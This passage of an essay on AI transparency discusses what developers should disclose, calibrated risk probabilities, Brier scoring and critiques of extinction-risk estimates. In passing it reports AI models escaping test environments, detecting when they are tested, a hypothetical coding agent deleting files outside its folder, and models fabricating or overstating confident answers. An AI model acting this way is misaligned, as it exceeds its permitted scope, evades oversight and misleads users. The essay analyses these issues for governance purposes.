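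Capability limits, failure modes and test methods matter to a buyer, and so does training data where it affects whether the tool suits the buyer's patients or customers. Developers owe this duty to their customers and to firms that build on the model. It translates easily into law, because governments already regulate what sellers say about their products and the EU's AI Act already entitles firms that build on a model to some of this information. But the argument does little to protect third parties, because a buyer who is content with a risk that falls on other people has no reason to pay to remove it.

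### Misleading by omission

It is wrong to mislead people for your own gain, and a company can do this with true statements by leaving out a fact that would change their meaning. Suppose a developer announces that outside experts tested its model and found no serious problems, but doesn't mention that the experts had only two days and no access to the model's tools. The announcement is misleading, so the developer must disclose those limits. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to state how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to publish.

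Bommasani and colleagues take their historical examples from the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive stated. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risks of climate change, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies.

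Both industries deceived people by claiming more doubt than their evidence justified. A duty to state calibrated uncertainty covers this kind of deception too, though people tend to think of the duty as a check on boasting. A developer that says "the science is still unsettled" when it knows its model can help a novice make a pathogen is as badly calibrated as one that promises the model is safe. A developer can't meet the duty by adding "we cannot be certain" to every finding.

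The argument covers all four subjects, including training data, and developers owe the duty to anyone who hears their statements. But it applies only once a company has said something. A developer that publishes nothing about its model's biological abilities hasn't misled anyone about them, unless its competitors all publish results on theirs and readers assume from its silence that it had nothing to report. So the principle that deceiving people is wrong can help determine how complete a disclosure must be, but it can't establish that a company has to make one.

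Legislators have turned part of this moral duty into law by banning materially misleading statements. The rest probably has to remain a moral duty. A chief executive who does not correct an interviewer's flattering mistake is being a little dishonest, but few people would want a court to impose a fine for it.

### Warning of known dangers

A maker who knows of a danger that users can't see should warn them if the warning takes little effort and would help them avoid harm. Suppose a developer finds that its coding agent deletes files outside its assigned folder in three jobs out of a thousand. The developer should tell its customers, because the warning takes only a paragraph and customers who know of the problem will keep backups.

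Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that American negligence law already gives voluntary AI standards some force. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, and industry custom doesn't settle the answer. In a 1932 case, operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although it was common practice, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. The case was about equipment, so applying it to warnings is an extension. But the same reasoning suggests that if every developer kept quiet about deleted files, none of them could rely on custom as an excuse.

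People can sue over a missing warning, so this argument has a legal basis even without an AI statute. But lawsuits come after the injury, and the injured person has to find out what the company knew. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the main American settlement came in 1998, when the four largest tobacco companies agreed to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing and verifying safety information early would spare responsible companies much of such litigation.

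A duty to warn only about known dangers also gives companies a reason to test less, because they then have less to warn about. The law can correct this by extending the duty to dangers a company should have known about, but then courts or regulators have to decide how much testing is enough.

Warnings can also be too vague to help. The first American cigarette label, in 1966, said that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that single line and fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness, because it doesn't tell users which mistakes to look for. A useful warning has to describe the failure and indicate roughly how often it happens.

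This argument supports only a duty to tell the people who use or deploy a system what its limits are, how it fails, and roughly how often. A ladder maker has to tell customers the maximum load, but it does not have to publish its stress tests or name its timber supplier.

### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers have to decide how to regulate AI before they have good evidence of its effects. If they act early, their rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, they may leave the public unprepared or be too late to prevent harm. Bommasani and colleagues take this "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some experts expect risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control to cause society-wide harm within months, while others think such harm is decades away.

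Developers already hold much of the evidence that could narrow this disagreement. They produced it for their own use, so disclosing it is a fairly small burden. A legislature can also repeal a reporting rule more easily than it can undo a disaster, so it should require disclosure first and use what it learns to decide whether stricter rules are needed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulation should improve society's "collective epistemic position", so that people can assess dangerous properties of AI before they emerge and recognise them when they do. They would apply the rules to companies that spend above a certain amount, rather than to models above a threshold of computing power. A computing threshold can exempt a model that legislators most need to hear about. For example, OpenAI's small model o1-mini outperformed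 many frontier models at coding, yet it would almost certainly have escaped the threshold in the bill that Newsom vetoed.

The argument depends on developers having evidence worth disclosing. Energy companies had such evidence. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, so a government that had seen their work could have acted on it decades earlier. It's less clear that AI developers have evidence as good. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe current evaluation methods as nascent and ad hoc. Publishing weak tests would still usefully show lawmakers how weak the tests are, but it wouldn't resolve the dilemma.

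California has since considered going further. On November 18, 2026, Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing, and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law yet and that the legislature returns on December 7. Supporters of disclosure would hope for this sequence, with reporting rules first and stricter ones once the risks are clearer. But SB 53 may deserve little of the credit, because the announcement cited dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, and the act doesn't generally require companies to report an escape that injures nobody.

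This argument supports a legal duty directly, and it doesn't depend on developers having wronged anyone. A government can require households to fill in census forms for much the same reason. The argument covers test methods, failure modes, capability limits and risk estimates, as well as training data when legislators are considering rules on copyright or privacy. However, a confidential report to the government would satisfy it, so the case for disclosure to anyone else has to rest on the other arguments.

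### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Supporters often point out that other hazardous industries already disclose such information. Makers of nonprescription medicines must meet quality benchmarks, make accurate health claims and warn against misuse. After a vaccine goes on sale, American health agencies collect reports of possible side effects. Bommasani and colleagues argue that these rules benefit companies, which know what standard to meet, and customers, who trust the product.

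A medicine is easier to test than a chatbot because it has a fixed composition, a stated dose and a particular condition to treat, so a trial can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. People may use the same chatbot to draft a will and to diagnose a rash, and its developer can change it overnight. There are no common standards for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Models can also often detect when someone is testing them.

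Harms are also harder to count in AI than in medicine, because people who study AI do not agree on what counts as an incident, whereas doctors broadly agree on what a seizure is. Bommasani and colleagues suggest starting with a short list of defined harms, since important reports tend to get lost in reporting systems that cover everything. They also cite evidence that few people comply with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, so a duty to report does not guarantee that harms will be reported.

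In aviation, the DO-178C standard requires manufacturers to document software throughout its life, and regulators audit the records. Engineers can trace a piece of aircraft software back to the requirement it implements. Nobody can do that for the billions of numbers in a language model. An AI developer could document a model's training and testing just as thoroughly, but the records wouldn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

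Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel, because a single accident could cost more than the industry could pay. The nuclear industry uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a plant is safe enough to run. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. They also cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Companies can complete all the required documents and still avoid important questions.

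Researchers disagree about how much AI developers can borrow from older industries. Some would apply those industries' controls with only minor changes. Rismani and colleagues, whom Kierans and colleagues cite, found that hazard analysis from aviation and medical devices uncovers problems in machine learning but has to be combined with continuous monitoring after release. That result supports using the older methods as a starting point, but gives no reason to expect them to be as precise for AI.

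The comparisons also differ in who receives the information. Medicine labels are for the public, but aviation's software records go mainly to regulators, and NASA keeps reports of flight safety incidents confidential. The two aviation examples therefore support reporting to an authority more than publishing.

### Making candour enforceable

Supporters of a duty to disclose say it can be made enforceable by specifying which documents developers must disclose and judging their contents by what was reasonable at the time. A law that required only that developers "be candid" would be too vague to enforce. A company couldn't tell whether it had to publish every failed experiment and every engineer's private worry, and a prosecutor could find an omission in almost any document.

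Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* does the first part in two pages. A company covered by it would have to:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and name a corporate officer responsible for it;
- publish a system card with each new model or substantial new capability, summarising the tests, results and required safeguards;
- certify publicly that it has complied with the framework;
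- identify and briefly justify anything it redacts.

An official can check most of this without judging anyone's candour, by looking at whether the system card was on the website on release day. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* puts the suggested size thresholds at about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The state attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, and companies would have 30 days to correct a breach. That period is sensible for publishing a missing page, but less so for correcting a false claim that customers have already acted on.

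Applying the ban on misleading statements requires judgement. A court would have to decide what a competent developer with the same evidence would have said, much as the court in 1932 had to decide what a competent tugboat owner would have carried. The developer whose agent deletes files in three jobs out of a thousand could reasonably call the deletions rare, but couldn't say they never happen. Courts regularly make such decisions, so the standard is workable even though close cases will be hard to predict.

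Outsiders can also compare specified documents in detail, which they could not do with general promises to be honest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria.

This precision comes with a much narrower duty. Anthropic's proposal doesn't cover training data, ordinary reliability or numerical probabilities, so the hospital in the earlier example would learn little from it. Its ban on misleading statements applies only to claims about compliance with a company's own framework, whereas SB 53 also covers claims about catastrophic risk. Anthropic would also gain from the proposal, because it already published documents of this kind and the law would make its rivals do the same. Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, presents this as an advantage in *Senator Wiener Expands AI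 Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, saying that turning voluntary commitments into law creates "a level playing field".

American constitutional law may limit how many disclosures can be required. Compelling a company to publish something can infringe its freedom of speech, and Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the burden isn't undue and the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The number of tests a model failed fits that description, but an estimate of the chance that the model will help cause an epidemic may not. A state could therefore find it harder to compel disclosure of the estimate than of the test results behind it.

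## The case for requiring probabilities

Test results show how a model behaved, but few readers can work out from them how likely the model is to cause harm. The developer's safety team is better placed to judge. Supporters of calibrated probabilities want the team to publish its judgement as a number, so that others can use it and check it later.

In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff makes the general argument that experts have a duty to inform the people who rely on them, which includes admitting what they don't know. Advice is of little use to someone who can't tell how sound it is. It can also do harm if it inspires unwarranted confidence, or if it sounds so hesitant that someone else's overstated claim prevails.

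A decision-maker therefore needs to know how confident the expert is and how far to trust that confidence. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected probability judgements from foreign policy experts for many years and found that they were generally overconfident. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. A minister can take "70%" at face value from the weather forecasters but should discount the same figure from the foreign policy experts. AI developers have published few estimates that anyone could check, so it is hard to know which group they resemble.

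Even when a probability is small, its size can settle a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. It is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 1%. An official who reads only that the risk is "very low" can't tell whether the safeguard is worth buying.

People who get no number tend to supply their own. In October 2005, during the bird flu scare, Fischhoff and his colleagues asked a group of public health experts and a group of technology experts how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the health experts put it at around 10%, while the technology experts gave higher figures. Fischhoff suspects the technology experts had noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high. But the health experts expected the virus to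 kill about 15% of those it infected, so a 10% chance was enough to worry them. Fischhoff could not find the probability anywhere in the extensive press coverage. When no pandemic came, the public could not tell whether officials had exaggerated.

### Developers' labels in 2026

Anthropic uses words to grade alignment risk, roughly the risk that a model causes serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions. An Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk of sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated alignment risk "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview". Opus 4.6 was one of those earlier models, so "very low" covers two levels of risk that the company considers different.

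Anthropic changed the label again in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after those incidents. This phrase could mean the company now thinks harm is more likely, or that it is less sure of its old estimate.

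Nobody can score risk labels such as "very low" for accuracy, because scoring requires a defined event, a deadline and a probability. Anthropic refers to "later catastrophic outcomes" in the Opus 4.6 report, "significantly harmful outcomes" in the Opus 5 card and "catastrophic harm" in the Fable 5.1 card, and it gives no dates for its verdicts. "Very low" might mean one in 20 or one in 100,000. If a model caused a disaster next year, the company could truthfully reply that it had never ruled one out. Ten years without a disaster would be consistent with "very low", "low" or "moderate" risk.

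In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" when the body had "very low". This fixed a drafting error, while the August change was a reassessment of the danger, but readers could not tell how large the difference was in either case.

The same vagueness limits what an outside reviewer can do. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, whose reviewers had seen unpublished material, wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The reviewers could criticise the argument, but no later event could show whether "very low" was right.

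Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, which Fischhoff reproduces, explains that US intelligence analysts use "we cannot rule out" for an "unlikely—or even remote—event" whose consequences make it worth mentioning. OpenAI may have meant all along that a Critical rating was quite likely, or only that it hadn't finished testing. If it had said "60% by the end of September", the classification would have given us one resolved forecast, although OpenAI also judged the outcome.

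### How people and models read "likely"

Even people who agree on a phrase can disagree about what it means. In 1951 American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what probability they had in mind when they agreed to those words. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

People ask chatbots to summarise documents and answer questions about risk, which creates another point at which expressions of probability can be misread. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that uses "likely" for an 80% chance and a person who takes the word to mean 65%. The study behind the article, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), compared models' readings of 17 expressions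 with answers from 123 people. GPT-4's readings differed significantly from the human ones on 12 of the 17. Its median for "likely" was 15 percentage points away from the human median, while the medians for "almost certain" and "about even" matched. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" also differed by 40 percentage points between English and Chinese prompts.

Newer models do better. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a probability for each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other words higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for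 people. The human figure averages people who take "possible" to mean almost no chance with people who take it to mean about 50%.

People don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites. If they did, the probabilities they assign to the two words would add up to 100%, but Petridis and colleagues report that people's averages add up to 85%, and the models' to about 96%. The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

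The models had little context. Petridis and colleagues tested the words on their own, and Tang and colleagues put them in short narratives. A developer's "unlikely" comes with much more context, which may narrow its meaning, so readers of a system card might agree more about what it means than these studies suggest, although Kent's colleagues had plenty of context and still disagreed.

### How to make a forecast that can be scored

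A developer that wanted to put a number on a risk could do it in six steps:

1. Define an event that a stranger could check. "Our model causes a serious cyber incident" is too vague. "A national cybersecurity agency publicly attributes a break-in at a hospital, bank or utility to an agent running on our model" is clear enough.
2. Set a date, such as December 31, 2027.
3. Collect estimates. Each member of the safety team writes down a probability before hearing the others, and the team then discusses them and revises. If the final estimates are 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 20%, the developer reports the median of 5% along with the range.
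4. Record the forecast, its exact wording and the safeguards it assumes with a regulator or in a public archive, so that nobody can quietly edit it.
5. Resolve it. On the chosen date, someone who doesn't work for the developer decides whether the event happened.
6. Publish the score together with all the forecasts, including the embarrassing ones.

The first step is probably the hardest. Fischhoff points out that when people misunderstand a 70% chance of rain, they are usually confused about the event rather than the number. They are unsure whether it means rain over 70% of the area, for 70% of the day, or a 70% chance of measurable rain at the weather station, which is what American forecasters mean.

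Developers can also forecast dates and quantities by giving a range. Suppose a company gives ranges that it expects to contain the right answer 90% of the time. If clearly more than a tenth of the answers fall outside those ranges, the company is overconfident. The risk-tier forecasts that the EU's Code of Practice requires could be scored this way.

Most of the forecasts should concern events that happen fairly often, so that a record builds up quickly. For example, a developer could forecast whether an outside tester will get round the model's biological safeguards within 60 days of release, whether the next model will solve more than half of a given set of hacking tasks, or whether the company will report more than five serious incidents this year. It could answer dozens of such questions a year. It is disputed whether a good record would justify trusting the company's estimate of a rare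 catastrophe, but a bad record would be a strong reason to doubt it.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim came true or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all the claims:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

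N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability stated for claim i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always states 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a developer states 90% confidence in each of ten claims, and six turn out to be true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, which divided by ten gives a score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. If the developer had stated 60% each time, each true claim would have added 0.16 and each false one 0.36, for a score of 0.24.

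Even ten claims can expose gross overconfidence. If the claims were independent and each had a 90% chance of coming true, six or fewer would come true in only about one of every 80 sets of ten.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. Suppose a safety team thinks a claim is 60% likely. If it states probability p, its expected score is 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is lowest, and so best, when p is 0.6. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score from 0.24 to 0.33. If the rule averaged the unsquared differences instead, the team would do best by claiming to be 100% sure.

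A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being very informative. The developer that stated 60% for all ten claims was calibrated, but it couldn't tell which claims would come true. Suppose another developer gives 80% to five of the claims, four of which come true, and 40% to the other five, two of which come true. It is also calibrated, and its score is 0.20 because it separated the stronger claims from the weaker ones. Fischhoff calls this ability resolution and treats it separately from calibration. A developer should publish its calibration, its resolution and its overall score.

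A company could still get a good score by choosing easy questions. Fischhoff's example is Oregon's Willamette Valley, where a forecaster would often be right just by predicting rain in winter and none in summer. A regulator could prevent this by asking every developer the same questions and comparing their answers. If one company gives a 5% chance to an event that its rivals put at 30%, officials would have a reason to ask why before anything goes wrong.

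Scoring could also help honest employees. Without it, Fischhoff writes, experts may reasonably fear that their superiors will reward bravado or waffling over candour. A researcher who says 15% in a meeting where everyone else says "negligible" may look disloyal, but several years of scored estimates would show whose were better.

A short list of well-defined words, which some people would prefer to percentages, would be a large improvement on today's labels but would convey less information than percentages do. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites studies of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. When they say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% than to 20% of the time. AI safety teams may not forecast that well, but scoring their estimates would show how much precision is justified.

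### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, has dealt with the same problem by giving its authors two scales. One attaches a range of probabilities to each word:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
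| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The other scale runs from very low to very high confidence. Authors choose a level based on how much evidence they have, how good it is and how consistent it is. A 50% probability may be based on a century of data, as with a coin toss, or on almost no evidence.

Separate scales for likelihood and confidence would have clarified Anthropic's change in August. The company could have raised the likelihood if it thought harm had become more likely, or kept the likelihood and lowered its confidence if the incidents had only made it less sure of its earlier estimate. A higher likelihood is a reason for more safeguards, while low confidence is mainly a reason for more testing and a wider safety margin.

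Developers would need either plain numbers or finer categories for very low probabilities than the climate panel uses. The panel's "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from zero to one in 100, but for an event that could kill thousands of people, one in 200 and one in a million are very different risks.

### Numerical targets for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation routinely use such small numbers. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a person living near a reactor should be no more than a thousandth as likely to be killed quickly by a reactor accident as to die in any other kind of accident. The commission also uses a working benchmark of a one in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core suffers serious damage. A country with 100 reactors that all just met this benchmark would expect about one such accident a century, and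 its voters could decide whether that was acceptable.

Rules for large airliners require that a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable". Aviation regulators have tied that phrase, which is no more precise than "very low", to a figure of about one in a billion per hour of flight, so engineers can check a design against it. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour, the chance is about one in ten billion, which meets the target. If one electrical fault can disable both systems, the calculation no longer holds, and the engineers have to explain why such a fault is rare enough.

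Nuclear and aviation regulators set the acceptable level of risk before anyone assesses a particular reactor or aircraft. An AI developer that calls a risk "acceptable" without giving a number can change what it means by that to suit the model it wants to release. If it had to commit to a limit, for example no more than a one in 10,000 chance a year that its models cause a thousand deaths, it would also have to show how it estimated that risk. The comparison supports setting a target more strongly than it supports trusting the estimates, because engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, while AI developers lack comparable records for their models.

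### The model's own confidence

Developers have much better data on how often their models' answers are right. They can ask a model thousands of questions, have it state a probability with each answer, and group the answers by that probability. For each group, they measure the gap between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers. Calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

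Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% in the other 50, of which 30 are right. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error is the average, 10 points. A model that was right 65% of the time and always stated 65% would have no calibration error, but its users would learn nothing about which answers to double-check. Developers should therefore report the Brier score as well.

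The way developers grade their models often makes calibration worse. Adam Kalai and three co-authors argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Developers who choose between models by their scores on such tests will tend to pick models that guess when they are unsure.

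Kalai and his co-authors propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and penalising wrong answers by t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model's confidence is 80%, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it is −0.2, so "I don't know" is the better response. At exactly 75%, both options have an expected score of zero.

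Some developers already penalise wrong answers. In a factual test that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5, the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, and abstaining scores zero. Under this rule, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. Opus 5 had an 11% higher rate of right answers than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also a 6% higher rate of wrong ones. If those are percentage points, Opus 5 scores 5 points higher. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, it would score 7 points lower (11 − 3 × 6 = −7). The choice of threshold can therefore decide which model looks better. A threshold of 50% may suit a quiz player, but a hospital would want a much higher one.

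Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave answers it was unsure about. Yet the model got nearly full marks on the company's "Overconfidence" test. That test only checks whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command, so a good result doesn't show that the model is calibrated when it answers questions about medicine or law.

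#### What a duty would require

A duty to report calibration would take fairly little work to meet. The developer would test each model on questions it hadn't seen in training, in the subjects and languages that customers use, and publish how often its answers were right at each level of confidence. Users mostly see confidence expressed in words, so the developer should test those words too. It could report, for example, that answers the model called "likely" were right 71% of the time, which would let anyone judge how reliably the model uses the word.

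A duty to improve calibration is harder to write, because no known method guarantees it in ordinary use. Rudner and Toner describe several imperfect methods. A developer can train a number of models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, but this is expensive, and all the models may agree on the same wrong answer. Another method, conformal prediction, can guarantee that the true value falls within the stated range for 95 out of 100 similar forecasts, but only if the data the model receives in use come from the same source as its training data, and often they don't. A law could reasonably require developers to measure calibration, to stop rewarding guesses in training, and to explain any release in which calibration got worse. It would be unreasonable to fine a company whenever its model was overconfident on a new kind of question.

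Some evidence suggests that developers could convey uncertainty better with the information they already have. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before the final stages of training and much less so afterwards. A review by Steyvers and Peters, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that the probabilities a model computes for its words predict its accuracy better than the confidence it expresses in its answers. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, mainly on an early version of Opus 5 and on conversations that monitoring had flagged. When the model made up facts, the descriptions sometimes identified them as fabrications. If this finding holds more widely, some false answers result from a failure to express doubt already present in the model, and developers could train or design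 their products to show that doubt.

How a product presents its answers also matters. In another study that Petridis and colleagues cite, people systematically overestimated the accuracy of chatbots' answers, and longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answer was right. A developer could publish an excellent calibration table and still mislead most of its users, who will see a long, fluent answer and never open the system card. A duty meant to protect these users would have to cover the confidence expressed in the answer itself.

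## The case against requiring probabilities

Critics argue that if a law made developers state the probability of an AI catastrophe, the public would get guesses that looked like measurements. Weather forecasters learned to give accurate odds by predicting rain thousands of times and finding out the next day whether they were right, but nobody has had such practice with AI catastrophes. Critics object mainly to probabilities for harms that have never happened. Their objection has little force against rates a developer can measure, such as how often its model answers trivia questions correctly.

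### Where a probability could come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make this argument about estimates of the risk of human extinction. They largely accept that people can give a probability to a unique event, but they object that a government that restricts its citizens has to be able to explain why. If the state bans openly released models because of a 10% risk, a company that loses money can fairly ask where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to answer, and that AI forecasters can't use any of them.

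One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, called a reference class. The insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar, but its estimates might vary by only 20% or so depending on the choice. For AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Data on today's AI don't help much. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that an analysis of deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but people are worried about later systems.

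A forecaster without past cases can sometimes calculate a probability from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to estimate how often large ones occur. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin farming worldwide. AI forecasters have no theory this good. Some assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as many computations as a human brain, but even if that were true, we wouldn't know whether people could control the machine.

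The remaining option is to ask for trust based on a forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is very good at calling elections and who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because skill at calling elections doesn't carry over to predicting alien landings. The same objection applies to the proposal that developers build a record on frequent events, because a safety team's success at predicting test scores doesn't show that it can predict rare events.

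In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and few people on either side changed their minds. The gap has not closed since. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI safety institute, puts the risk at around 50%, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, though he may not have meant the risk by 2100.

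These differences matter because so many lives are at stake. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. A government that took the 1% figure seriously might stop AI development altogether.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at governments that would restrict AI because of high risk estimates. They don't object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions, and they deliberately leave aside why a forecaster might underestimate the risk. In a release document, a developer relies on a low estimate to justify exposing the public to its model, so by the same principle it should have to explain where that estimate came from.

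### Uncertainty without odds

Someone who rolls a fair die knows all the possible outcomes and the chance of each. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati contrast this with "severe uncertainty", in which people may be able to list the outcomes but can't give their odds. They argue that general-purpose models create this kind of uncertainty because people can put them to so many uses. For example, anyone can foresee that criminals will try to make a code-writing model produce malware, but it isn't clear how to estimate the probability before many people are using the model. Developers have to publish their assessments at about the time of release, when they have the least data. The EU's AI Act defines risk partly by the probability of harm, so assessing risk under the Act involves estimating probabilities for the models where this is hardest.

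Sometimes no later event could show whether a probability was right. A doctor can use a 70% chance of bacterial infection because a laboratory test can eventually show whether the infection is bacterial. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a doctor deciding whether to record a suspicion of domestic abuse in a patient's notes. That decision depends on the patient's safety and wishes, and on professional norms that are still changing. The paper proposes that doctors, ethicists and patients' advocates work out together how an AI system should express doubt in such cases. A duty to report a model's calibration can therefore cover only questions that have a right answer.

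In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), the Georgetown researcher Andrew Lohn takes a middle position. He would keep asking experts for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He gives the example of a die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star and at most four do, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6 and the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Judging by the faces you have seen, you might put the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you don't know.

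Suppose a safety team assigns 2% of its confidence to serious harm, 58% to no serious harm, and 40% to what it doesn't know. Belief in harm is 2% and its Plausibility is 42%. Lohn's formula leaves out the 40% and gives a probability of 2/(2 + 58), or about 3%. Another team that assigned 3% to serious harm, 97% to no serious harm, and nothing to ignorance would also report 3%, although it would know far more about its model. Officials who received only the probability couldn't tell the two teams apart.

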